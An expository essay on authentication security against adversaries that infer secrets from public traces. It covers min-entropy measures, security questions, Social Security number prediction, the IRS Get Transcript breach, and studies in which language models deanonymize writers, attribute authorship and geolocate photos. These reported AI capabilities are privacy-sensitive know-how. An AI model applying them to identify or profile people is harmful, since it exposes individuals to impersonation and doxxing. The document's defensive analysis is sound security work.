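# Authentication against adversaries with superhuman inference from public data

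## How authentication works and what the adversary is assumed to do

Authentication means checking that someone is who they claim to be. A bank does it when a customer logs in, a help desk does it when an employee phones about a lost password, and a parent does it without thinking on hearing a child's voice on the phone. Each check relies on something an impostor supposedly cannot know or do. The bank may assume that few people know the customer's mother's maiden name, and the parent assumes that nobody else sounds like the child.

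Such assumptions were safer when researching a single person took hours of skilled work and a good imitation took talent. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes both easier. People leave a lot of information in public, including posts, photographs, recordings, official records and data from old breaches that still circulates. A program that can read all of this, draw conclusions from it and produce a convincing voice is a serious threat to some kinds of authentication and almost irrelevant to others. Telling them apart requires an exact account of what such an adversary can do, and a way to measure how much of a secret is still unknown to the adversary after it has read everything.

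### Enrolment, login and recovery

The claimant is the party who says who they are, and the verifier is the party who checks. An authenticator is whatever the claimant uses to prove identity, such as a password, a phone or a security key. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) define these terms in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies and which private organisations may choose to adopt.

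At enrolment, the organisation opens an account and records which authenticators belong to it. If the user's real-world identity matters, someone first examines a driving licence or similar evidence and confirms that the applicant is its rightful owner, a step called identity proofing. At login, the claimant names an account and the verifier asks for proof. The authenticator then produces an output, such as a typed password or a signed message, and the verifier checks it against what the organisation recorded at enrolment.

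A successful login shows the verifier that whoever is logging in controls the right authenticator. The verifier can then conclude, with reasonable confidence, that this is the same person who logged in before. Whether that person is the one named on the account depends on how carefully someone, possibly at another organisation, checked their identity at registration. As NIST describes the roles, one organisation can register users, hold their authenticators and verify logins, or several can divide the work.

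Account recovery is the route by which a user who has lost their authenticator gets back in. Temoshok and colleagues recognise four general methods:

- a recovery code that the user saved at enrolment, with at least 64 random bits
- a shorter code, of at least six digits, that the service sends to an address or phone number on file
- a code that the service sends to a trusted friend or relative
- a repeat of the original identity proofing

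They call the replacement of lost authenticators "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms", mostly for economic reasons. Users who have lost a phone have few other ways to prove their identity, and call centres cost money, so organisations fall back on cheaper and often less secure checks. A caller can also deceive a human agent who helps with recovery. An account with an excellent login but a poor recovery process is therefore poorly protected, since an attacker can choose which one to attack.

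### Something known, held, or part of the person

Textbooks sort authenticators into three factors: something you know, something you have and something you are. An attacker may guess a password or watch someone type it. A thief can take a phone, and malicious software can copy a key from a laptop. A forger can replicate a fingerprint. When a system requires two different factors, the attacker must succeed at two different kinds of attack.

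The third factor, biometrics, always relies on an approximate comparison, unlike the other two. No two photographs of a face are identical, so the system accepts anything close enough. The false match rate is how often it accepts a different person who makes no effort to imitate the user. Temoshok and colleagues set a maximum rate of one in 10,000. They warn that this rate doesn't cover active impersonation, and that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", since anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on objects they touch. For these reasons, they allow a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator.

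The three factors are useful, but they are a poor guide to what a very good guesser or imitator can defeat. For example, a printed list of recovery codes and a tamper-resistant chip both count as something you have. Anybody who learns the random numbers on the list has the authenticator, whereas the chip holds a key that never leaves the hardware. Assessing how either would fare requires specifying what the attacker can do.

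### The adversary

We assume the adversary has three abilities. It can collect all of a person's public traces, meaning everything about that person that an outsider can lawfully or easily collect, including leaked data in circulation. It can draw inferences from those traces better than any human expert. It can also imitate the person in speech, images, video or prose as closely as the traces allow.

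The assumption is useful even if no existing system can infer this well. If a scheme withstands such an adversary, it will also withstand next year's AI models, so nobody needs to forecast how capable those will be. But the assumption is pessimistic, and a scheme that fails under it might hold for years against real attackers, whose ability to infer has to be measured.

Theft is a different thing from inference, and the adversary gets no credit for it. Theft needs access to a device or a system: someone takes the phone, plants software that records keystrokes, breaks into the server or bribes an employee. Of the sixteen kinds of threat to authenticators that Temoshok and colleagues list, most need access of this sort. Better inference and imitation bear most directly on only a few:

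- online guessing, in which the attacker tries likely values at the real login page
- the counterfeiting of biometric characteristics
- phishing, in which the attacker poses as the verifier and the user hands over the secret
- social engineering, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or an administrator and asks for it

Theft and inference require different defences. Stronger locks and malware-free devices help against a thief, but not against someone who works out the answer to a security question from a decade of family photographs, because that person never touches anything the user owns.

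A leaked password file is a borderline case. Breaking into a company to copy the file is theft, but once the file circulates, its contents are public traces like any other. If a user still relies on a password from that file, the adversary doesn't need to infer it.

### How much the traces give away

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on deriving cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other imprecise data, supply the measure. Let S be the secret and T the traces. The adversary reads the traces t of one particular person, after which some values of the secret look likelier than others. Its best single guess is the likeliest value, and the chance that this guess is right is the largest of the probabilities P(s | t). Different people leave different traces, so the last step is to average over them:

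guessing probability = Σₜ P(t) · maxₛ P(s | t)

average min-entropy = −log₂ (guessing probability)

The second line expresses the first in bits. Every bit that a secret loses doubles the adversary's chance.

If a security question has 1,000 equally likely answers, an adversary without any traces has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly, which amounts to about 10 bits of protection. If the traces make one answer 50% likely, only 1 bit is left. The question has then lost nine tenths of its protection, even though the adversary is still quite unsure of the answer.

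It matters a good deal that the average is taken before the logarithm. Suppose the traces reveal the answer for half of all users and nothing about the other half, whose answers can each be guessed with probability 0.001. The average guessing probability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.001, or 0.5005, so the average min-entropy is just under 1 bit. Calculating the bits for each group and then averaging them would give about (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 bits, which corresponds to a one in 32 chance of guessing correctly. That greatly overstates the security of a system in which an attacker gets into half the accounts on the first try. Dodis and colleagues give a more extreme case with a 1,000-bit string that the adversary sees half the time. Averaging the bits gives 500 bits of security, although the adversary guesses the string slightly more than half the time.

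Some people's secrets can also be easier to guess than the average suggests, but only to a limited degree. Dodis and colleagues prove that, except with probability δ, a person's traces leave at least the average min-entropy minus log₂(1/δ) bits. If the average is 20 bits and δ is 1%, traces leave fewer than about 13.4 bits for at most one person in a hundred, who may well be an executive with twenty years of interviews online. At 13.4 bits, a single guess has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of success.

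The same paper bounds how much a piece of information can weaken a secret. Information that can take at most 2^λ values lowers the secret's average min-entropy by at most λ bits, so a yes-or-no fact removes at most one bit and a fact with eight possible values removes at most three. This bound is reassuring when an outsider knows only one or two things about a person, but it gives no useful guarantee for a 10-bit secret whose owner has posted in public for years, because the traces then contain many thousands of bits and a handful of them may be enough to reveal the secret.

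Attackers usually get more than one guess. For a given set of traces, no value of the secret is more likely than the best guess, so k different guesses together succeed with at most k times its probability. Averaging over people shows that k guesses succeed with probability at most k times the guessing probability. This bound can be loose. In the example with one answer at 50%, the bound for two guesses is 100%, but the actual probability of success is about 50.05% if the other 999 answers are equally likely.

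A random six-digit code, by contrast, doesn't depend on who the user is, so every value has a probability of one in a million whatever the traces contain. One hundred guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Temoshok and colleagues limit consecutive failed attempts to 100 in most cases, as a compromise between the likelihood of a correct guess against such a code and the trouble of locking out legitimate users.

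That calculation does not depend on the adversary's intelligence, because guessing probability describes the best possible guesser, one who draws every conclusion that the traces support. Progress in AI can bring real attackers closer to that limit but never past it. Against a random code, where the limit is one in a million, a schoolchild and the best AI system have the same chance.

Secrets that people choose are harder to assess, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Temoshok and colleagues concede that estimating entropy for user-chosen passwords is difficult, and they base their rules mainly on length. Experiments can set a lower bound on how guessable these secrets are, but not an upper bound. If a program guesses 30% of a group's answers on the first try, the guessing probability for that group is around 30% or higher. If it guesses none, the secrets have been shown to resist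 only that program, and a better one might still succeed.

### Keys that the public data already determines

Public-key authenticators fail this test completely, yet they are among the strongest available. The user signs with a private key and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. But the public key determines the private key, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could work out one from the other. Once the public key is among the traces, the guessing probability is therefore 1 and the average min-entropy is zero.

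The private key is protected by the amount of computation needed to find it. Temoshok and colleagues accept a minimum strength of 112 bits, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need more than 160 million years. Cryptographers call this computational security. A random code has information-theoretic security, meaning that the adversary lacks the information needed to determine it and no amount of computing will supply it.

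Computational security assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved this, but many people have looked for fast methods of solving them and failed. An adversary gets no closer to a private key by inferring more from public traces, though greater mathematical ability might conceivably help.

Stored passwords need both kinds of protection. A well-run server keeps a scrambled version of each password, produced by a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. As Dodis and colleagues point out, the definition of a one-way function guarantees this difficulty only when the input is uniformly random, and human passwords are far from random. Someone who has stolen the scrambled file can run likely passwords through the same function and look for a match, with no limit on attempts. Temoshok and colleagues put the current rate at many billions of tries per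 second. At that speed, trying all million values of a six-digit code would take less than a thousandth of a second, so the code's security depends on the limit of 100 attempts as much as on its randomness.

### Three assumptions

An authentication scheme can rest on secrecy, on the difficulty of imitation or on computational hardness. Secrecy means that the adversary lacks a piece of information and cannot infer it. Security questions, passwords and random codes all depend on secrecy, but the reasons for expecting it to hold are very different. Computational hardness protects cryptographic keys.

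Authentication that relies on difficulty of imitation differs from the other kinds because the adversary may know exactly what it has to produce, such as a face. Guessing probability is little use as a measure here, since there may be nothing left to guess. The relevant measure is the chance that the verifier accepts the best copy the adversary can make, which is also different from the false match rate. Alaca, Abdou and van Oorschot (2017), in *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes*, treat resistance to mimicry as a separate element of defence and observe that most proposed alternatives to web passwords, despite their different designs, still rely on knowledge of some secret.

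Standards have begun to treat imitation as a separate threat. NIST completed the current revision of its guidelines in July 2025, and the changes since 2017 include controls against forged media such as deepfakes.

Large websites often mix the assumptions. *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication* (Bonneau, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2016) describes authentication as a classification problem in which the password is one signal among many. For example, a login from an unfamiliar country may prompt a further check. Temoshok and colleagues permit the use of such signals to lower risk but do not count them as an authentication factor. That seems right against an adversary who studies people, since someone's home city and working hours are hardly secret.

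### Resilience to targeted impersonation

The idea that a scheme should withstand someone who has studied the user is older than current AI. *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, 2012) rated 35 authentication schemes on 25 benefits, with eight for usability, six for ease of deployment and eleven for security. It judged whether each scheme offered, almost offered or did not offer each benefit. None of the schemes kept every benefit of ordinary passwords, which partly explains why passwords are still around.

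One of the security benefits is resilience to targeted impersonation, which means that an acquaintance or a skilled investigator cannot impersonate a specific user by exploiting personal details such as a birth date or the names of relatives. Personal knowledge questions are the standard example of a scheme that lacks it. In 2012 a skilled investigator was expensive, so few people were worth investigating. An adversary with superhuman inference can do the same work cheaply enough to make everyone worth investigating.

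Two further benefits concern guessing without any special knowledge of the user. For throttled guessing, where the verifier limits the rate, the authors suggest as a benchmark that an attacker with 10 guesses per account per day should break into at most 1% of accounts in a year. A random six-digit code passes, since 3,650 guesses succeed about 0.37% of the time. For unthrottled guessing the attacker gets 2⁴⁰ or even 2⁶⁴ attempts per account and should still reach fewer than 1%. Some of their ratings on all three benefits:

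| Scheme | Targeted impersonation | Throttled guessing | Unthrottled guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Almost resilient | Not resilient | Not resilient |
| Firefox password manager with a master password | Almost resilient | Not resilient | Not resilient |
| LastPass, a password manager that can generate random passwords | Almost resilient | Almost resilient | Almost resilient |
| One-time code by text message | Resilient | Resilient | Resilient |
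| Card reader that produces one-time codes for a bank | Resilient | Resilient | Resilient |
| Phoolproof, a design with cryptographic keys on a phone plus a password | Resilient | Resilient | Resilient |

The schemes with full marks all use a code or key unrelated to the user's life. The rating for passwords on targeted impersonation deserves less trust. Bonneau and colleagues called it perhaps generous, and they gave it because, as of 2012, no user studies had established how well acquaintances could guess passwords.

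The full marks for text-message codes also need a qualification. Temoshok and colleagues describe an attacker who persuades a mobile operator to redirect the victim's number and then receives the code. This works even though the code is unpredictable, because the attacker impersonates the victim to a different verifier, the mobile operator, whose checks may rest on the same personal details that the code was meant to make irrelevant. The 2012 framework is weak here because its benefit for recovery from loss covers how convenient recovery is for the user, but not how well it resists an impostor.

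## What AI can infer from public traces

Researchers can measure how well existing AI systems draw conclusions from public traces, though a perfect guesser might do better. Most measurements are of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from vast amounts of text and can draw conclusions from text they have never seen.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal facts from text. The researchers collected real profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where people mostly post under pseudonyms, and had models infer facts such as each writer's location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and their first three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. People doing the same work cost 100 times as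 much and took 240 times as long.

Those models are now long out of date, and later research has moved from inferring facts about a writer to identifying the writer. This matters for authentication because identifying a writer can link their separate accounts. Someone may keep a careful profile under their own name while discussing their first school and childhood pets on a pseudonymous account. If an outsider can link the two, everything on the pseudonymous account becomes part of that person's public traces.

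### From an account to a name

It is hard to test whether AI can name anonymous people, because nobody can check the answers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with people who weren't anonymous. These were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as web search) a summary of what remained.

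The agent correctly named the people behind 226 of the 338 profiles, or 67%. It gave a wrong name 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. In nearly all the remaining cases, it declined to answer. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

In a second experiment, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The results depend on how cautious the system is, so they report both precision, the share of its answers that are right, and recall, the share of all the people that it matches correctly. At 99% precision, the language models reached 45.1% recall, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings.

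The old method did so badly because it needs structured data, such as a table of ratings, and most of what people leave online is ordinary prose. It still works fairly well on structured data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents running on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 reproduced the classic attack, which originally required a purpose-built program. The agents received noisy fragments of people's Netflix histories and only general instructions to compare them with a pool of 1,000 users.

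A larger pool of candidate accounts protects people only to a limited extent. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues matched 68% of the LinkedIn profiles when there were 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% when there were 89,000. How much a person has posted matters more. In another test, the researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film comments into two halves and tried to match them. At the same precision, they succeeded for 3% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

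These numbers may not hold for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues say that the Hacker News profiles in their study were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their own LinkedIn page evidently don't mind being found. They expect the rate of false identifications to carry over to real cases better than the rate of successes.

They also tested their agent on a more realistic case, using redacted interviews that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they had no way to confirm this. Scientists who describe their own published work are unusually easy to look up. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen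 and Li (2026) searched for matches across all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, which also covers other occupations, and could verify only 43, or 3.4%.

Wen and Li then built a test with known answers from 822 synthetic interviews, each grounded in public information about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The five best of fifteen model configurations named 47% to 48% of these people. Three models could name 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. For the six strongest configurations with web search, answers the model marked as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time. An average success rate of under half therefore understates the exposure of the people a model does identify, because its confidence ratings usually indicate which answers are correct.

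### Recognising a writer from a single text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it, and the model named her. It also recognised a college application essay from 15 years earlier, she wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names, although some of its wrong guesses were mutual friends.

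*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale version of this kind of trial. Models were given a single text, with no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. The biggest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One co-author, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part alone so that the others would not see the reviews.

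Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, identified the right reviewer 55% of the time. Given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it reached 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. A random pick from that list would be right about 0.03% of the time, or 11.8 bits of average min-entropy. A 76% success rate leaves at most 0.4 bits.

The same model's results on other texts varied enormously:

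| Text | Correctly attributed |
|---|---|
| Peer reviews for journals in the Nature family | 78% |
| New research papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 46% |
| Short stories and excerpts over 4,000 words | 43% |
| Short stories and excerpts under 500 words | 14% |
| Reddit comments, all users | 31% |
| Reddit comments, users with over 500 posts in that community in the past year | 69% |
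| Reddit comments, users with no posts there in the past year | 2% |

Most of this variation comes from how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each conference reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. More computation helps when a person is only slightly familiar to the model. For Reddit accounts in this group, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

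The models identify authors from both a text's subject and its style. Given only topic keywords for 34 new papers, Claude Opus 5.5 identified an author in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. Changing style therefore only partly hides someone who keeps writing about the same specialised subject.

Short everyday messages reveal less. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could link anonymous chatbot conversations to its registered users. With a threshold that wrongly matched at most 10% of strangers, they linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people who used a coding assistant, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. The coding group had only about 30 people, so that range is rough. Programs trained to match texts by the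 same author also do worse on short texts. On *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test, the best of them put a correct match among its top five for 19% of short documents and 54% of very long ones.

### Locating a photograph

A photograph can reveal where someone lives, studied or got married, even if nobody has written the place down. To measure how well AI can infer a photograph's location, researchers often use GeoGuessr, a game in which players look at street-level images and mark the location on a map.

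Expert players still outperform AI models in the most direct comparison. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), the best of 23 models was Claude Opus 4.8, with an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km. The experts' score was equivalent to 70 km, but this uses the better of two players' guesses in each round, which overstates how well a single expert would do. Anthropic has since released newer models. Researchers at Georgia Tech, who worked with the reigning world champion and other top players, concluded that models are almost as good as the best people at finding the place but struggle to explain how they did it.

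Models easily outperform ordinary people. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience played 380 rounds. Their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km, and leading models did better. One test, *TimeSpot* (2026), puts AI ahead of experts, with an average error of 893 km against 1,040 km, but its human figures are projections, so the result is weak evidence that models have overtaken the best people.

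A model with an average error of hundreds of kilometres can still place some photographs almost exactly. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how to protect photos, GPT-5 came within 1 km of the true location for 20% of unaltered test images, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 23%. An error of 1 km is small enough to suggest which local school someone went to. Both models came within 25 km for at least half of the images. Newer models have since been released.

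### Better than people, or only cheaper

AI's proven advantage over people in inferring personal facts and linking accounts is speed and price. Lermen and colleagues say that their system relies on the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, but does in minutes what could take a person hours. At their prices, investigating 10,000 people would cost $10,000 to $40,000. A determined human with enough time might do as well on any one person, but hiring investigators for all 10,000 would be impractical.

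Recognising authors is the task on which AI is most likely to have superhuman accuracy. Desai and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so the evidence is indirect. But the conference reviews came from 3,342 people, and any one reader is very unlikely to know how that many researchers write. A close colleague might well match the model on a few of them.

Cheap AI exposes facts that a good investigator could always have worked out, and AI with superhuman accuracy, where it exists, also exposes facts that seemed impossible for anyone to infer.

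### What people and software can hide

People can withhold personal facts only if they can tell what their writing reveals, and often they can't. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short online comments, each chosen so that a language model could infer one fact about the writer, such as age or occupation. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight kinds of fact. They identified the fact the model could infer 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). They also often worried about facts that the comment did not reveal.

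The researchers then told participants which fact was exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool that detects explicit personal details, succeeded with 24% when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it used more general words. Both Rescriber figures count only the comments in which it found something to change.

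One comment mentioned a ghost said to haunt the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model could still infer the city. A participant prevented this by turning the comment into a local ghost story about an executed man. Simple rewording was the most common strategy and the least effective. Among the rewrites that Wang and colleagues examined closely, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for generalising and 71% for adding ambiguity. They deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures for this analysis, so the percentages help compare strategies but overstate how often each one works. The comments were also synthetic, and people might try harder to protect their own secrets.

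Automatic rewriting only sometimes helps hide who wrote a text. When Desai and colleagues had one model disguise the style of private peer reviews, two other models' accuracy at identifying the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. Rewriting did little to hide famous writers. Of 34 stories by authors it knew very well, Opus 5.5 recognised 32 before rewriting and about 28 afterwards. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting tools barely affected their ability to link chatbot conversations.

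Removing names offers even less protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85% of the interviews. Replacing real details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

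A fall in accuracy can be misleading. *Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that replaces a male emoji with a female one. An adversary then confidently guesses the wrong sex, which counts as a success for the tool if accuracy is the only measure. But if the tool always made this swap, anyone who knew about it could reverse the guess, and the text would reveal exactly as much as before. The guessing probability falls only if an adversary who accounts for the tool is left less certain.

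Altering photographs can hide the street where they were taken much better than the region. The alterations in *Hiding in Plain Sight* reduced the share of images that models placed within 1 km of their true location to between 0% and 3%, but the models still placed 58% to 83% of the altered images within 200 km.

All these defences also have to work against future models. If today's models can't infer private details from a post, better ones may still be able to, and deleting the post doesn't affect models that have already learned from it.

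### What inference cannot reach

A model can infer a fact from public traces only if the two are connected. When a model fails to name someone who has published very little, the connection may be too faint for that model to detect. In Reddit tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified 8% of the comments from accounts unfamiliar to it at maximum reasoning effort, and none at lower effort. It is unclear how long a low profile will continue to protect people.

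A randomly generated value, such as a 64-bit recovery code, has no connection to its owner's life, so no model can infer it as long as it stays undisclosed. If the code is visible in a photograph of someone's desk, the adversary can read it. Phone numbers and bank account numbers can be nearly as arbitrary, but people write them on forms and invoices, and companies keep them in databases that leak.

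## Security questions and passwords

In a personal-knowledge check, the claimant must give a fact about their own life. Sometimes the user has registered the answer in advance, such as the name of a first pet. In other cases, the organisation takes its questions from credit files or government records, which lets it check people it has never dealt with. These record-based questions are known as "out-of-wallet" questions because a stolen wallet would not contain the answers. A typical example is "Which lender issued your car loan?"

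Security questions and passwords both assume that outsiders don't know the secret. This was often untrue even before language models could infer personal facts from ordinary prose, and attackers far less skilled at inference than today's AI exploited this.

### Answers the user registered

An attacker can get past a security question by researching a particular person or by trying the most common answers. Research worked fairly well even when people did it by hand. *What's in a Name?* (Bonneau, 2010) cites one study that found 30% of people's mothers' maiden names in marriage and birth records, and another in which friends and family guessed about a quarter of the answers. Trying common answers worked less often but required no research. *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (The Register, 2010) reports that Bonneau and two colleagues analysed 270 million names from Facebook and found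 that an attacker had a one in 80 chance of guessing an answer such as a mother's maiden name within three attempts.

Google had much better data: hundreds of millions of real answers and the outcomes of millions of attempts to recover accounts. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, used this data to measure both how guessable the answers were and how often users remembered them. Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, a summary for Google's security blog, give these examples:

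| Question | Users' language | Guesses | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English | 1 | 19.7% |
| Favourite food | Korean | 10 | 43% |
| City of birth | Korean | 10 | 39% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic | 10 | Nearly 24% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish | 10 | 21% |

The attacker in these calculations knows only the user's language. Pizza was the most common favourite food among English speakers, and guessing it succeeds 19.7% of the time, which corresponds to 2.3 bits of average min-entropy. The average min-entropy is even lower for an attacker who has also read the user's restaurant reviews.

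Users weakened security questions that have long, varied answers by giving false ones. With one guess, an ideal attacker would get 4.2% of English speakers' answers to "Frequent flyer number?", according to a 2016 summary of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*. A single guess would almost never match a real number, but many users invented the same false ones. In a survey, 37% of the users who admitted giving false answers said they wanted to make their answers harder to guess.

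The answers to the safer questions were also the hardest to remember. English-speaking users in the US recalled their father's middle name 76% of the time and their first phone number 55% of the time, but their library card number only 22% of the time and their frequent flyer number 9%. Overall, 40% of these users could not recall their answer when they needed it, whereas codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that finding questions that are both secure and memorable is close to impossible. A user can register a random string as their mother's maiden name, but must then store it like a second password.

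A second security question adds almost no protection against an attacker who can find both answers in one record. Bursztein and Caron calculated that an attacker with ten guesses would get the city of birth 6.9% of the time and the father's middle name 14.6% of the time, but both only 1% of the time. Legitimate users would recall both 59% of the time. The 1% figure multiplies the two chances, which is reasonable for an attacker who guesses blindly, but one who has found the user's birth record may have both answers.

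By 2015 Google used security questions only when a text message or backup email didn't work, and never as the sole proof of account ownership.

### Facts that organisations hold about people

US organisations have long treated knowledge of a person's Social Security number as evidence of identity. The government introduced these nine-digit numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings and never designed them to be secret. In *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) showed that outsiders could often predict much of a number from its owner's state and date of birth.

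This was possible because the government assigned numbers in a regular order within each state. From 1989, a nationwide programme gave most newborns a number shortly after birth, so people born in the same state at about the same time had similar numbers. Acquisti and Gross found the pattern in a public file of dead people's numbers. They tested their predictions on more than half a million records from the file, excluding each record from the data they used to predict it.

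The first guess at the first five digits of a Social Security number was right for 44% of people born between 1989 and 2003, compared with 7% of those born between 1973 and 1988. A thousand guesses were enough to find the whole number for 8.5% of the younger group and 0.8% of the older one. People born in small states were much more exposed because those states issued numbers more slowly. The predicted first five digits were correct for 90% of people born in Vermont in 1995, but for only 2% of those born in California in 1980.

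A Social Security number made of nine random digits would provide about 30 bits of protection. Acquisti and Gross found the full numbers of 0.9% of the younger group within 100 attempts. The best single guess must therefore succeed at least 0.009% of the time on average, so the numbers provide at most 13.4 bits of protection for this group. The researchers needed only ordinary statistics, and nobody had leaked these people's numbers.

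Acquisti and Gross also tried the method on living people, using birth details from the social network profiles of 621 students, most of them born in populous states before 1989. The university checked the predictions and disclosed only the totals. The first five digits of the Social Security number were right for 6.3% of the students, roughly the rate that the test on dead people's records would suggest for the same states and years. They stress that a prediction is not yet identity theft, since an attacker still needs somewhere to test the guesses without being stopped.

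The Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random on June 25, 2011. *Consequences of Social Security Number Randomization* (Kestenbaum, 2012) reports that it had by then issued about 466 million numbers under the old system and had about 423 million left. A random draw from the remaining pool has about 28.7 bits of min-entropy, but people with older numbers are no safer than before. Randomness also stops helping once a company leaks the number.

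Criminals used leaked data to attack the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In January 2014 the IRS launched Get Transcript, which let people download their tax records. The agency had rated the risk of impersonation as low. The service sent a confirmation code to whatever email address the user supplied. Receiving it showed only that the user could read that mailbox. The user then entered five personal details and answered out-of-wallet questions.

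In May 2015 IRS security staff noticed that many confirmation emails were bouncing, and a week later the agency took the service offline. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, broke down the first group of suspicious attempts in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016). Of 224,688 attempts, 151,943 (68%) got past the five personal details. Of those, 124,870 (82%) also got past the out-of-wallet questions, which only the taxpayer should have been able to answer.

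According to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016), the IRS estimated that about 22% of legitimate taxpayers failed the process. About 78% therefore passed, compared with 56% of the suspicious attempts, some of which failed only because of system errors. The pass rate for legitimate taxpayers was only about 1.4 times the rate for suspicious attempts, so passing was very weak evidence of identity.

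The IRS later put the number of accounts affected at 724,000, although some of the suspicious visits may have been legitimate. It linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent tax returns to the incident and stopped most of them, but paid $490 million in refunds on 63,000. Monitoring was poor, and TIGTA found that one user had tried to authenticate 902 times in 24 hours in July 2014. Stricter limits on attempts would have helped against guessing, but much less against criminals who already had the right answers from data stolen elsewhere.

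The Journal of Accountancy reports that the inspector general told Congress that data breaches, freely available information and online commerce had made knowledge-based checks less secure. AI that can link accounts and locate photographs weakens these checks further, because it can supply facts such as a former address even if no breach has exposed them. When the IRS brought Get Transcript back in June 2016, it required more than one authentication factor. It expected even more legitimate taxpayers to fail the new process, but they could still have a transcript mailed to their address on file.

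### Passwords that people choose

No official record lists a person's password, but people often build passwords from names and dates in their own lives or from their other passwords. Researchers can measure how much this information helps an attacker by testing guesses against real passwords from past leaks.

*Targeted online password guessing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied attackers who had a user's personal details and their password for another account. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) adapted language models to the task. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) focused on people who alter an old password for a new account, and *MDIGuess* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combined old passwords, personal details and lists of popular passwords.

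| Study | What the attacker knows about the user | Guesses | Passwords guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | Another password and personal details | 100 | Over 73% for ordinary users, over 32% for security-savvy users |
| Zou and colleagues, 2025 | Personal details | 100 | 12.5% to 31.6% for ordinary users |
| Li and Wang, 2026 | Another password, different from the target | 100 | 25.4% for ordinary users, 10.3% for security-savvy users |
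| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Old passwords and personal details | 1,000 | 35.1% on average |

For comparison, 100 guesses at a random three-digit code would succeed 10% of the time. Most of these attackers do better than that against ordinary users' passwords, even though the passwords are longer and can contain letters.

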